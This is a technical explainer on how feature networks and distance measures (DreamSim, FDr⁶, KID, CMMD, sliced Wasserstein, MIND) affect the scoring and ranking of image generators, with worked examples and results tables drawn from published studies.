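Fu and colleagues ran a separate test to check that the answers did not depend on the type of question. They showed people images for half a second each and asked whether two of them were identical. Distances that predicted the earlier choices well also tended to predict which pairs people would mistake for the same image.

DreamSim passes a picture through DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2), CLIP and OpenCLIP (an open reimplementation of CLIP), and joins their outputs into one long vector. The distance between images a and b is

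D(a, b) = 1 − cos(f(a), f(b)),

where f(a) is the vector for image a. Let d₀ and d₁ be the distances from the reference to the two candidates, and suppose that people chose the second. Training then reduces the penalty

max(0, 0.05 − (d₀ − d₁)).

If d₀ is 0.30 and d₁ is 0.28, the candidates are in the right order but only 0.02 apart, so the penalty is 0.03. The penalty is zero once the gap is at least 0.05. The researchers adjusted only about 0.67% of each network's parameters using LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the existing layers. This worked better than retraining all the parameters, which would need more than 16,000 triplets.

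The table shows how often each distance agreed with people on 2,120 triplets kept out of training, where guessing would score 50%.

| Distance | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| PSNR (pixel differences) | 57.1% |
| LPIPS | 70.7% |
| CLIP | 83.1% |
| DISTS (a learned distance for structure and texture) | 86.0% |
| OpenCLIP | 87.6% |
| DINO | 90.1% |
| All three networks joined, before adjustment | 90.8% |
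| DreamSim | 96.2% |

Most of DreamSim's gain over DINO came from training on human choices, and combining the networks added little. The 96.2% figure applies only to triplets on which people agreed completely, which were a fifth of the original set. People disagreed about the rest, so no single distance could match everyone on them.

DreamSim's agreement with people also depends on the kind of similarity being tested. Its training improved agreement on Zhang and colleagues' patches, which were not in its training data, but reduced agreement on THINGS, a dataset of people's judgments about which kinds of object are alike. People in the THINGS study compared concepts, such as whether a kitchen is more like a giraffe or a beach, while each of DreamSim's training triplets contained three pictures of the same sort of thing.

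### Foreground, colour and faces

Fu and colleagues altered images and measured how often DreamSim's choices changed. Replacing the foreground with noise changed more choices than replacing the background did. Removing colour, shading or structure also had a large effect. Mirroring the reference image had the smallest effect.

The DreamSim paper also compared DreamSim's choices on 10,000 random COCO triplets with simple image measurements, such as the area covered by objects (cars, people) and by background (sky, road). DreamSim's choices matched the object measurement 58.7% of the time, against 53.8% for LPIPS and 55.1% for OpenCLIP. DINO was almost level with DreamSim at 58.3%, so much of the emphasis on objects may well come from DINO. For background, DreamSim (59.5%) was below LPIPS (61.3%) but slightly above DINO and OpenCLIP. All these figures are close to the 50% expected by chance,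 so DreamSim's emphasis on the foreground is a tendency that is strong only in comparison with older distances.

DreamSim was more sensitive to colour than DINO and OpenCLIP, but less sensitive than LPIPS. Generator scores based on CLIP or DINO features may give little weight to colour errors that people notice immediately.

DreamSim's training data contains few faces. It excludes categories such as "man" and "baby" because Stable Diffusion 1.4 often drew people badly, and human faces appear in less than 0.5% of the dataset. DreamSim's choices on COCO still responded to the presence of people, but that is far from detecting a misshapen mouth. When DreamSim is used to score a portrait generator, any sensitivity to faces comes mostly from the three original networks.

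### A distance between two images or between two sets

DreamSim is usually used as its developers intended, to measure the distance between two images. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (Zhao and Simoncelli, 2026) uses it to compare two models that take a picture of a texture, such as bark or grass, and generate new samples of it. The researchers computed the DreamSim distance between each of 5,640 originals and ten samples from each model. Their model did better on 2,398 textures and the older one on 2,112, with 1,130 ties. They note that a distance between pairs of images cannot measure the diversity of the samples, so they used FID for that.

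*Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024) presents DreamSim as a more human-aligned alternative to FID, but the formula it gives is the cosine distance between two images, which cannot replace FID's comparison of two sets of images.

FD-DreamSim compares two sets of images by computing the Fréchet distance from the mean and covariance of DreamSim's vectors, instead of using DreamSim's cosine formula. Stein and colleagues computed it for 41 generators on four datasets and found that it followed human judgements of realism much better than FID did, except on ImageNet. FD-DreamSim appears to be rare compared with DreamSim's distance between two images, and far rarer than FID or FD-DINOv2.

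DreamSim's agreement with people on triplets is weak evidence that FD-DreamSim is a good score. The network was trained to order two candidates that came from the same prompt. A set of ImageNet pictures spans 1,000 classes, so much of its feature covariance comes from differences between classes, which the triplets did not cover. Judging by the result on THINGS, the training may even have made the features slightly worse at representing those differences.

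DreamSim was trained on triplets of images that all came from a single generative model, so training did not reward it for separating real photographs from synthetic ones, the difference an evaluator wants the distance to reflect. The training labels were human judgments of similarity, and people may judge a flawed picture of a dog to be very similar to a perfect one.

The two uses also differ in whether the length of the vectors matters. The DreamSim distance between two images is 0 if their vectors point the same way, even if one is twice as long as the other. The Fréchet distance depends on Euclidean distances, so length affects it unless the evaluator first rescales every vector to length 1. Someone reporting FD-DreamSim should state whether they rescaled the vectors.

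Much about FD-DreamSim remains untested. Stein and colleagues left it out of their heatmap comparison because the heatmap method is hard to apply to DreamSim's three joined networks. They measured how quickly the distance stabilizes as the number of images grows for Inception, CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, but not for DreamSim. DreamSim has 1,792 features and Inception has 2,048, so if the bias grows with the square of the number of features, FD-DreamSim would need about three quarters as many images as FID. Comparing the three joined networks before and after they were adjusted to human choices would show whether the adjustment helps when comparing sets of images. For now, FD-DreamSim is more useful for checking another metric than as the main score.

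### Random weights for images unlike photographs

All four networks learned mainly from photographs or, in DreamSim's case, from synthetic images that imitate them. Medical scans, handwritten digits and spectrograms (pictures of sound, with time on one axis and pitch on the other) look very different from photographs. Inception will still produce 2,048 numbers for a spectrogram, but they describe visual features it learned for recognising objects such as washbasins and terriers.

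*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) proposes using an untrained convolutional network with random weights. Such a network still combines neighbouring pixels into larger and larger patterns, so images with different patterns generally get different features. Its features are also not biased toward any kind of object, because it has had no training data.

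On handwritten digits and spectrograms, Naeem and colleagues found that random features gave more sensible results than features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. They describe random features as giving a broader view of the differences between two sets, which suggests that these features are better at catching large errors than subtle ones. For ordinary photographs a trained network is the better choice, because no training has made random features insensitive to changes that people ignore.

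Each random draw of the weights gives a different score for the same images, so anyone who uses this method needs to score every generator with the same weights and publish those weights with the results. Repeating the comparison with a few other draws would show whether the ranking depends on which weights were drawn.

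## How model rankings change with the feature network

On ImageNet, real photographs no longer get the best FID. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured an FID of 1.68 between the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and the training set. They ran existing generators through the same pipeline, and 13 of the 23 entries scored lower, the best at 1.01. Generators they trained directly on the Fréchet distance reached 0.72. Yet people can still tell generated images from real ones, and even the researchers' strongest generator lost to real photographs in a vote they held.

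A generator might score better than real photographs because the reference is its training set, so its images can resemble the training photographs more closely than new photographs do. Small-sample bias and guidance tuned to FID can also favour the generator. The score for real photographs varies between studies. Luzi and colleagues got 3.7 for the same two sets of photographs, perhaps because they used different resizing or Inception weights.

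Another possible reason is that Inception's features miss most of the remaining differences between generated images and photographs. Scoring the same images with other feature networks can test this.

### Dividing by the distance of real photographs

Averaging raw Fréchet distances from different networks makes no sense, because the same set of generated images can have a distance of 0.59 with one network and 143.69 with another. Yang and colleagues therefore divide each distance by the one that real validation images get with the same network:

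FDr = FD(generated images, training set) / FD(validation images, training set).

A ratio of 1 means that the generated images are as close to the training set as new real photographs are. FDr^k is the average of the ratio over k feature networks. The researchers used six networks, so their score is FDr⁶. The table shows this calculation for pMF-B, a relative of MeanFlow that generates pixels in one step.

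| Feature network | What it learned from | Validation images | pMF-B | FDr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet labels | 1.68 | 3.31 | 1.98 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | Filling in hidden parts of images, then ImageNet labels | 56.87 | 109.54 | 1.93 |
| DINOv2 | Different views of the same image | 14.19 | 143.69 | 10.13 |
| MAE | Filling in hidden parts of images | 0.04 | 0.59 | 13.81 |
| SigLIP2 | Images and captions | 0.60 | 18.77 | 31.03 |
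| CLIP | Images and captions | 5.60 | 130.61 | 23.30 |

For DINOv2, the ratio is 143.69 / 14.19 = 10.13. The six ratios add up to 82.18, and dividing by six gives an FDr⁶ of 13.70. (The researchers divided unrounded distances, so some rows, such as MAE's, do not divide exactly.)

The ratio compares squared distances, so pMF-B's 10.13 on DINOv2 features means its images are about 3.2 times as far from the training set as real images are. Yang and colleagues overlook the squaring when they read a ratio of 2 as twice as far.

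Reproducing the score depends on two details of the six networks. The paper lists ConvNeXt-v2 as self-supervised, but the version it used was later trained on ImageNet labels, so two of the six networks are ImageNet classifiers. The CLIP features are the 1,024 numbers from the image network's last layer rather than the 768 that CLIP compares with text, so the distances do not match an FD-CLIP computed on the 768.

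### Generators that change places

The next table gives FID, the six ratios and their average for five of the generators.

| Generator | FID | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP2 | CLIP | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR-L | 1.01 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 3.29 | 4.20 | 6.60 | 5.98 | 3.57 |
| RAE-XL | 1.16 | 0.69 | 1.79 | 2.11 | 3.30 | 3.79 | 7.87 | 3.26 |
| Drift-L (pixel) | 1.43 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 6.33 | 6.51 | 22.13 | 26.49 | 10.51 |
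| PixNerd-XL | 2.10 | 1.25 | 1.21 | 3.57 | 3.56 | 9.12 | 11.36 | 5.01 |
| SiT-XL | 2.12 | 1.26 | 2.02 | 7.89 | 5.62 | 16.14 | 17.69 | 8.44 |

Drift-L, which generates an image in one step, has a clearly better FID than PixNerd-XL, which takes 100 steps (1.43 against 2.10). But PixNerd-XL has the better FDr⁶, at about half of Drift-L's (5.01 against 10.51). Drift-L is closer to the training set when measured with the two networks trained on ImageNet labels, while PixNerd-XL is closer with the other four.

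Four of the 23 entries beat real photographs on ConvNeXt features, but none came close on the other four networks, where the lowest ratios were 2.11 with DINOv2, 2.52 with MAE, 3.79 with SigLIP2 and 5.98 with CLIP. Inception's features therefore seem to miss much of the remaining difference between generated and real images.

FID and FDr⁶ rank most of the 23 entries similarly, and reversals as large as the one between Drift-L and PixNerd-XL are uncommon. The rank correlation between the two metrics is about 0.69, where 1 would mean the same order. It rises to about 0.91 without PixNerd-XL and the two Drift-L models, one of which generates pixels and the other compressed image codes. However, a generator's FID alone does not show whether FDr⁶ would rank it very differently.

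Rankings also differ among the newer networks. RAE-XL has lower ratios than BAR-L with DINOv2, MAE and SigLIP2, but higher ones with Inception, ConvNeXt and CLIP. RAE-XL is built on DINOv2 features, which may explain why it has the lowest DINOv2 ratio of all 23 entries but only the fourth lowest with CLIP.

### How much the average depends on its ingredients

FDr⁶ gives the six ratios equal weight, so the largest ratios dominate the sum. For pMF-B, SigLIP2 and CLIP contribute 54.33 of the total 82.18, or about two thirds, while Inception and ConvNeXt together contribute less than 5%. The score therefore mostly measures distance in two networks trained with captions.

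Leaving these two out changes some rankings. The average of the other four ratios is 3.61 for Drift-L (pixel) and 4.20 for SiT-XL, so Drift-L would move ahead of SiT-XL, even though Drift-L has the worse FDr⁶. PixNerd-XL would still beat both with 2.40. Its lead over Drift-L is therefore more robust than Drift-L's rank among the other models.

The ratios also depend on how close the validation images are to the training set in each network's feature space. The closer they are, the larger the ratios and the more that network counts in the average. Yang and colleagues conclude from the low ConvNeXt and Inception ratios that some feature spaces are easier to saturate than others. The ratios may be low partly because a classifier usually fits the photographs it trained on more closely than new ones. That would put the validation images further from the training set and make any generator look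 better.

A geometric mean, which multiplies the six ratios and takes the sixth root, would avoid this dependence, because the validation distances cancel when two generators are compared. BAR-L and RAE-XL are nearly tied on this measure, at 2.53 and 2.52. The gap between their FDr⁶ scores (3.57 against 3.26) comes from the averaging method, so it is weak evidence that RAE-XL is better.

FDr⁶ also compares only means and covariances, and it needs held-out real images from the same source as the reference set, which small collections may not have. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the value depends on the choice of networks and believe that all six miss some visible flaws. They present the score as more robust than FID but not as a replacement for human evaluation. A paper that reports FDr⁶ should also report the six separate ratios, which are more informative than their average.

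### The best guidance depends on the network

The feature network also affects which generator settings score best. *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (2023) measured this for EDM2, a family of ImageNet diffusion models in six sizes. At 512 pixels, the small model had its lowest FID at a guidance scale of 1.4 and its lowest FD-DINOv2 at 1.9, which was clearly too strong by FID.

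FID and FD-DINOv2 disagreed even more about another setting, the length of the weight average. A finished diffusion model usually uses a running average of its weights during training, and developers choose how far back the average reaches. The EDM2 researchers saved snapshots during training so that they could try many lengths afterwards, and expressed each length as a percentage of the training time. Without guidance, the best length was 13% for FID and 19% for FD-DINOv2. With guidance at 1.4, it was 2% for FID and 14% for FD-DINOv2, and each score was very poor at the other's best length. After a brief look at the images, the researchers thought the settings with the best FD-DINOv2 gave more coherent pictures overall.

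For the four models below, the table gives the lowest score the researchers found with and without guidance.

| Model | FID, no guidance | FID, guided | FD-DINOv2, no guidance | FD-DINOv2, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 2.56 | 2.23 | 68.64 | 52.32 |
| EDM2-L | 2.06 | 1.88 | 52.25 | 38.20 |
| EDM2-XL | 1.96 | 1.85 | 45.96 | 35.67 |
| EDM2-XXL | 1.91 | 1.81 | 42.84 | 33.09 |

Both scores put the models in the same order, but the gaps differ. Guidance lowered the largest model's FID by 5% and its FD-DINOv2 by 23%. Between the two largest guided models, FID fell by 2% and FD-DINOv2 by 7%. Judging by Dufour and colleagues' tests on SiT, chance can produce a difference of about 2% between two training runs, but 7% is well beyond that. FD-DINOv2 therefore separated the strongest models in this family better than FID did.

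Later work on EDM2 often searches for the best settings separately for each score. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (2024) uses guidance only during part of the noise removal. For the largest model, the lowest FID (1.40) came from a guidance scale of 2.0 at noise levels between 0.19 and 1.61, which covered 6 of the 32 steps. The lowest FD-DINOv2 (29.16) came from a scale of 2.9 at noise levels between 0.60 and 5.00. Noise is highest early in the process, when a picture's broad layout forms, so the higher range for FD-DINOv2 fits the impression that this score gives more weight to overall coherence.

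*Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (2024) guides each model with a smaller, less trained copy. It searches for the best guidance scale and the best averaging length for each model, separately for FID and FD-DINOv2. On ImageNet at 64 pixels, it reports record scores of 1.01 for FID and 31.85 for FD-DINOv2. These scores may come from different settings, so a user may not be able to get both from one configuration. Readers of any table that reports both scores should check whether they come from the same images.

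A change in the guidance schedule can also improve one score but not the other. *DogFit* (2025) adapts a pretrained diffusion model to a new kind of image and builds guidance into the training. Postponing the guidance until the model had stabilised improved both FID and FD-DINOv2. Restricting it to the later steps of noise removal improved FID but brought little or no gain in FD-DINOv2 on most datasets. The paper attributes the FID gain to the adapted model keeping the global structure it inherited, which forms early in noise removal.

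Recent papers still tend to put FID first. Martorella, Galashov and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models*, tried guidance scales from 1.0 to 6.0 in steps of 0.1 for each model and reported the best result. The main text gives only FID, and an appendix gives FD-DINOv2 and several other scores. FID and FD-DINOv2 agreed on the main finding. With four sampling steps, FID fell from 43.6 for the earlier method to 13.2 for the new one, and FD-DINOv2 fell from 801.8 to 318.8, a gap so large that the choice of network hardly matters.

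The comparison by Yang and colleagues probably has this kind of bias. They sampled the generators in their vote at the settings with the best FID. They made the FDr⁶ table with official code, which often comes with such settings too. With stronger guidance, some generators might get lower DINOv2 and CLIP ratios, which could change the FDr⁶ ranking again.

### Medical scans

In *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, Woodland, Castelo and colleagues (2023) used 16 StyleGAN2 models to test whether a network trained on medical scans is the right choice for scoring generated scans. They trained one model for each combination of four datasets (chest X-rays, liver CT scans, brain MRI and heart MRI) and four augmentation settings (three methods and none).

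The study scored the models with eleven feature networks. Four designs came in two versions, one trained on ImageNet and one on RadImageNet, a database of 1.35 million annotated CT, MRI and ultrasound exams. The other three networks were trained only on ImageNet. Five specialists with medical degrees judged 20 images for each model, half of them real, and three radiologists also ranked the four chest X-ray models.

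On chest X-rays, all seven ImageNet networks ranked the models in the same order as the radiologists did. All four RadImageNet networks ranked the radiologists' second choice last or tied for last, and the RadImageNet version of Inception gave the best score to the model trained without augmentation. A thoracic radiologist had noticed that this model made several X-rays with obviously distorted anatomy.

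The liver scans gave a similar result. Specialists judged the model trained with an augmentation method called DiffAugment to be the best. Every ImageNet network also scored it best, but three of the four RadImageNet networks scored it worst, even though RadImageNet contains about 300,000 CT scans. The researchers suggest that networks trained to detect disease may focus on small regions and so score whole images badly.

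The finding that medical features can rank models badly is fairly solid, because the failures occurred with several network designs and on two kinds of scan. But the test was small, with twenty images per model, and the rankings of the brain MRI models were inconsistent for both the networks and the specialists. The paper also describes the correlation between the specialists' ratings and the distance on SwAV features as significant, although the correlation was 0.475 with a p-value of 0.064, which misses the paper's own threshold of 0.05.

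Woodland and colleagues also divided their distances by a distance between real images, but they computed the denominator between two random halves of the real images. For chest X-rays, the resulting ratios with ImageNet networks ran from 7.68 to 1,004.5. For liver scans, which came from only 20 CT studies, the lowest was 0.78. Random halves of a large dataset are nearly identical, which makes the denominator tiny, while halves of a small dataset differ more by chance. These ratios can rank models within one dataset and network, but comparing their sizes across datasets is not very informative.

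Some medical researchers train a feature network on their own data. Woodland and colleagues warn that the designer of a generator then also designs the score used to evaluate it, and that others cannot check a private network. A safer choice is a public network that is chosen before any results are in and tested against a few expert judgements.

### Images for training classifiers

Hospitals and researchers often want synthetic images for training diagnostic classifiers, so scores can be checked against classifier performance instead of human opinion. Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026), in *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, trained EDM2 models on 8,012 photographs of skin lesions in seven diagnostic classes. They generated images from four training checkpoints at four guidance scales and scored the 16 resulting sets. FID and FD-DINOv2 were both lowest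 for the last checkpoint, but FID was lowest without guidance and FD-DINOv2 at a guidance scale of 1.5. FID was also lowest at weaker guidance than FD-DINOv2 for EDM2 on ImageNet.

They then trained classifiers on 8,012 synthetic images drawn from each chosen set, with 30 different random draws, and tested them on 2,003 real photographs. They scored the classifiers by F2, averaged over the seven classes, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises missed lesions more than false alarms. The Swin-B classifier scored 0.511 when trained on the images chosen by FID, 0.485 on those chosen by FD-DINOv2, 0.475 on a random draw from all 16 sets and 0.542 on real photographs. With ResNet-50, the images chosen by FID led by only 0.008, which could be chance.

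This result favours Inception, but it is narrow. It compares two guidance settings of one generator, and variety may matter more for training a classifier than the look of each image. Both classifiers also trained only a final layer on frozen ImageNet features, which may have favoured images chosen with another network trained on ImageNet. The scores were also affected by a mismatch in class mix, since moles made up 38% of each generated set and 67% of the real one.

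The benefit also varied between diagnoses. For vascular lesions, the score was 0.680 with the FID-chosen images and 0.548 with random images. For dermatofibroma, a rare benign growth, it was 0.137 with the FID-chosen images and 0.156 with random images, a difference that was not statistically significant. A single distance computed over all seven classes cannot show which classes the generator handles badly.

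The feature network can matter even more when the comparison covers several datasets. In *Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction*, Desai and Narendra (2026) made synthetic positive examples by altering negative ones, for instance by turning horses into zebras. They used five datasets, including chest X-rays and skin lesions, and measured how well classifiers trained on the synthetic examples performed. A lower Fréchet distance should go with a better classifier, so a useful distance should have a strong negative correlation with performance. The correlation was −0.96 with ResNet-18 features, but 0.11 with DINOv2 and 0.52 with CLIP, so with CLIP a higher distance tended to go with a better classifier.

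The figures come from only five data points and compare distances across datasets, although their scale varies between datasets for reasons unrelated to quality. ResNet-18 was also one of the three classifier designs tested, which may have favored its features. The study is weak evidence for preferring ResNet-18, but it gives good reason not to assume that a newer feature network will predict usefulness better.

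### Weather edits of photographs

Developers of self-driving cars need pictures of rare conditions and can make them by editing ordinary photographs. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) used six methods to add fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 clear-day photographs from car cameras. Two methods were rule-based software libraries and four were AI image editors.

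The first measure of realism used CLIP features and a distance for single images instead of the Fréchet distance. It takes the distance from an edited image to real photographs of the target weather condition, adjusted for their covariance, and subtracts the distance to real photographs of all four conditions together. The second measure used a jury of three AI models that can interpret images. Each model compared the edited image with the original and accepted it only if the weather was convincing and the scene was otherwise unchanged.

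| Method | Average CLIP distance | Share accepted by the jury |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-Image-1 | 46.5 | 85.8% |
| Alibaba Qwen Image Edit Plus | 53.7 | 94.8% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.8 | 90.2% |
| Flux Kontext | 99.9 | 62.6% |
| imgaug (rule-based) | 201.5 | 26.3% |

CLIP distance and the jury both placed the AI editors far ahead of the rule-based software, but OpenAI's model was best by CLIP distance and only third with the jury. DINOv3, a successor of DINOv2, gave rankings consistent with CLIP's, so using a second feature network did not reveal the disagreement with the jury.

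Much of the reversal probably occurs because the distance does not use the original photograph, whereas pictures could also be rejected for changes to the scene. An editor can remove a car or move a building without worsening its distance if the result still resembles real rain. A change to the scene was the only complaint in 74% of the rejections of OpenAI's pictures. If only complaints about realism counted, the rejection rate would be about 4% for OpenAI's model and 2% for Qwen's, a much smaller gap than in the table.

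The jury accepted 95.8% of both Qwen's and Gemini's night pictures, yet every method's night pictures were 65 to 110 times as far from the reference as real night photographs were. Flux's night pictures had a CLIP distance that the researchers call moderate, but the jury accepted only 17.6% of them, apparently because they were too dark to make out the scene. Ruck and colleagues suspect that overall colour and brightness dominate the features of night scenes, and that the features do not capture whether headlights and street lamps are in sensible places.

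The jury is also an unreliable standard. It rejected 6.7% of real rain photographs and 8.3% of real snow photographs, and one juror accepted 43.8% of the edited pictures while another accepted 75.9%. In the cases where the two measures differed most, the researchers found the jury's verdicts closer to their own impressions, but they did not run a study with human judges.

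## Replacing the Fréchet distance with kernel or sliced distances

The Fréchet distance reduces each set of features to a mean and a covariance matrix. Kernel and sliced distances instead compare the features of the individual images. Both work with any feature network, so an evaluator can change the distance and the network independently.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that takes the features of two images and returns a number, which is larger when the images are more alike. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) combines three averages of this number: over pairs of generated images, over pairs of real images, and over mixed pairs of one generated and one real image. With x for generated images and y for real ones,

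MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y).

If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is 0. If the generated images differ in distribution from the real ones, the mixed pairs are less similar on average than pairs from the same set, and the result is positive.

The choice of kernel determines which differences count. With the plain product x·y as the kernel, MMD² is the squared distance between the two means, which is the first term of the Fréchet distance. The kernel (x·y + 1)² adds the variances and covariances, and (x·y + 1)³ adds skewness. The Gaussian kernel,

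k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

can in principle detect any difference between two distributions. The bandwidth σ sets how far apart two images can be and still count as similar.

The earlier example of a fair coin that gives −1 or +1 shows how much the choice of kernel matters. Its Fréchet distance from a standard normal distribution is 0. The cubic kernel also gives 0, because both distributions are symmetric and so have the same skewness. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the average similarity is 0.568 for two coin results, 0.577 for two normal draws and 0.551 for one of each, so MMD² is about 0.04. With a bandwidth of 10, MMD² is below 0.00000001, because nearly all pairs of points then have a similarity close to 1.

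### KID

Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, introduced the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which is MMD² on Inception features with the kernel

k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³,

where d is the number of features, 2,048. This kernel has no settings to tune. They also argue that a distance without a Gaussian assumption suits Inception features better, since about 2% of these are exactly zero.

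KID's main advantage is that its estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average for any number of images. The estimate leaves out the comparison of each image with itself. An image is usually more similar to itself than to any other image, so including these comparisons would raise the average similarity within each set but not between the two sets. This would inflate KID, especially for small sets. Between the training and test images of CIFAR-10, KID was essentially 0 with 2,000 images, while FID was still about 8.1 with 10,000. An estimate that averages 0 sometimes falls below it, so a slightly negative KID is normal.

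The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of images, so Bińkowski and colleagues recommend averaging the distance over small subsets. For most of their results, they drew 100 subsets of 1,000 images each from a pool of 25,000.

They also used KID to control training. Every 2,000 steps, a statistical test checked whether the GAN's images were closer to the real images than they had been 20,000 steps earlier. If three tests in a row didn't show an improvement, the program halved the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network.

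### CMMD

Jayasumana and colleagues proposed CMMD, which is MMD² computed on features from the largest CLIP model, with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 10. They multiply the result by 1,000 to make it easier to read.

"Rethinking FID" tests CMMD, its kernel distance on CLIP features, on damage subtler than blur or black rectangles. The experiment used VQGAN, a network that compresses pictures, to convert images from Muse, a text-to-image generator, into grids of codes. It then replaced some of the codes at random and decoded the result. With 20% of the codes replaced, the images were visibly worse, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02. CMMD worsened from 0.721 to 1.190, and it rose with every increase in damage. FID also improved at the first few levels of damage when COCO photographs were damaged in the same way and compared with the originals.

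Another test followed images as a generator refined them. Over Muse's eight refinement steps, the images clearly improved and CMMD fell steadily, but FID got worse. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the test covered the last few of 100 steps, where the changes are small. Haouchat, Ducotterd and colleagues (2026) repeated that test in *MSW* and found the same pattern.

| Step | FID | CMMD |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 15.8 | 0.669 |
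| 96 | 14.1 | 0.611 |
| 97 | 13.0 | 0.569 |
| 98 | 12.5 | 0.543 |
| 99 | 13.2 | 0.516 |
| 100 | 13.4 | 0.512 |

CMMD also needs far fewer images. Jayasumana and colleagues found that FID needed more than 20,000 images for a reliable value, while CMMD was consistent even with small sets. When Haouchat and colleagues repeated the test, FID with 1,000 images was almost five times its value with 30,000, while CMMD differed by only a few percent. CMMD is also faster to compute. For two sets of 30,000 images with 2,048 features each, MMD took 0.07 seconds on one of Google's AI chips and the Fréchet distance took 7 seconds. Both times are short compared with the time it takes to generate 30,000 images.

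CMMD differs from FID in both the network and the distance, so these tests do not show which change helped. The Gaussian kernel seems to contribute little. The CLIP vectors have length 1 and are therefore at most 2 apart, so with a bandwidth of 10 the kernel can only vary between exp(−4/200), or 0.980, and 1. Over that range it is almost linear in the squared distance, and a kernel that is linear in the squared distance measures only the distance between the means. CMMD is therefore roughly ten times the squared distance between the average CLIP vectors of the two sets.

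This would explain why the researchers saw little effect from changing the bandwidth, since a wider one mostly rescales the score. It would also explain why small sets of images suffice, since a mean takes few images to estimate. The drawback is that CMMD probably rises only slightly when a generator gets the average right but produces too little variety.

### The sliced Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance between the points themselves needs no Gaussian assumption, but it is hard to use in many dimensions, because finding the best pairing of n points can take on the order of n³ operations and the estimate converges extremely slowly as n grows. In one dimension, the best pairing simply matches the smallest value with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on. The sliced Wasserstein distance uses this shortcut many times:

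1. **Project.** Draw a random direction, and reduce each image's features to one number, its position along that direction.
2. **Sort.** Put the numbers for the generated images in order, and do the same for the real images.
3. **Compare.** Subtract the two lists item by item, square the differences and average them.
4. Repeat for many random directions and average the results.

Suppose three real images land at 0, 2 and 5 along one direction, and three generated images land at 1, 2 and 7. Pairing them in order gives differences of 1, 0 and 2, so the mean squared difference for this direction is (1 + 0 + 4)/3 = 5/3, or about 1.67. Any other pairing gives a larger value. For example, matching 0 with 2, 2 with 1 and 5 with 7 gives (4 + 1 + 4)/3 = 3. The Fréchet distance between the same two lists, with variances computed by dividing by 3, is about 1.32. It is lower because it ignores differences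 in shape beyond the mean and variance.

With unlimited images and directions, the sliced distance is 0 only if the two distributions are identical. With a finite number of images it is too high, as FID is, because two samples from the same distribution never match exactly, even after sorting. Sliced distances are comparable only if they use the same number of images, unless the evaluator corrects for this bias.

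### MIND

The Monge Inception Distance (MIND) of Berthet and colleagues is the sliced distance on Inception features, multiplied by 3d. If two sets differ only in their means, projecting onto a random direction in d dimensions keeps on average 1/d of the squared gap, and multiplying by d restores it. The factor 3 is a practical choice that brought MIND close to FID late in one training run, so a MIND of 5 does not mean the same as an FID of 5. About 100 to 1,000 random directions are enough, while 10 gave clearly worse results.

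The main test used five checkpoints from the training of one diffusion model. Berthet and colleagues drew random sets of images from each checkpoint 512 times and counted how often each score put all five in training order. MIND, MMD with a Gaussian kernel, and a "sliced FID" did about equally well. Sliced FID compares only the mean and standard deviation along each direction, so its success suggests that MIND does well in this test probably because it avoids the huge covariance matrix, rather than because it drops the Gaussian assumption. Projecting onto a random direction gives a weighted sum of all 2,048 features, and sums of many quantities tend towards a bell curve, so there may be little to compare beyond the mean and standard deviation. MIND does hold up better than sliced FID when someone deliberately matches the mean and covariance.

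They also altered real images in three ways at increasing strength: blurring them, pasting on five faint squares, and replacing 1 to 10% of them with celebrity faces. With 5,000 images or more, MIND and MMD ranked the levels equally well, and FID did worse on all three. MIND needed about 5,000 images to tell the model's images from real ones, and FID needed more than 10,000.

Once the features were extracted, MIND on 5,000 images took less than a hundredth of the time FID took, and less than a tenth of the memory FID or MMD used. The time saved by generating 45,000 fewer images will usually matter more.

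This evidence is fairly narrow. The main experiments use Inception features on 64×64-pixel ImageNet images, and the model tests use only one diffusion model. The checkpoint test also assumes that more training always gives better images. That assumption is reasonable for checkpoints far apart, but the test doesn't show that MIND can rank two strong generators of different designs.

### Same features, different distances

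Stein and colleagues computed 17 metrics with nine feature networks and tried to fix FID's flaws by changing the network. If the network matters much more than the distance, Fréchet and kernel distances on the same features should rank models almost identically. In published results, they mostly do.

KID and FID ranked the eight GANs that Bińkowski and colleagues trained on bedrooms in the same order, with FIDs from 31.95 to 292.77 and KIDs from 0.028 to 0.370. They also agreed on the order of three GANs trained on celebrity faces. Both were lower for a version of Muse that stopped refining its images early, although human raters strongly preferred the full version. Only CMMD was lower for the full version.

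*APEX* (Gallegati, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) tests the distance separately from the network. It compares the APEX score, a sliced distance with 512 random directions, with MMD on the same CLIP or DINOv2 features. The researchers damaged images from six datasets, including photographs, chest X-rays and satellite pictures, in 30 ways that ranged from noise to colour shifts. A score counted as detecting the damage if the distance between damaged and original images exceeded 95% of the distances between random samples of undamaged images.

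| Features | Distance | Damage detected |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Sliced | 96.7% |
| CLIP | MMD | 96.7% |
| DINOv2 | Sliced | 93.3% |
| DINOv2 | MMD | 93.3% |
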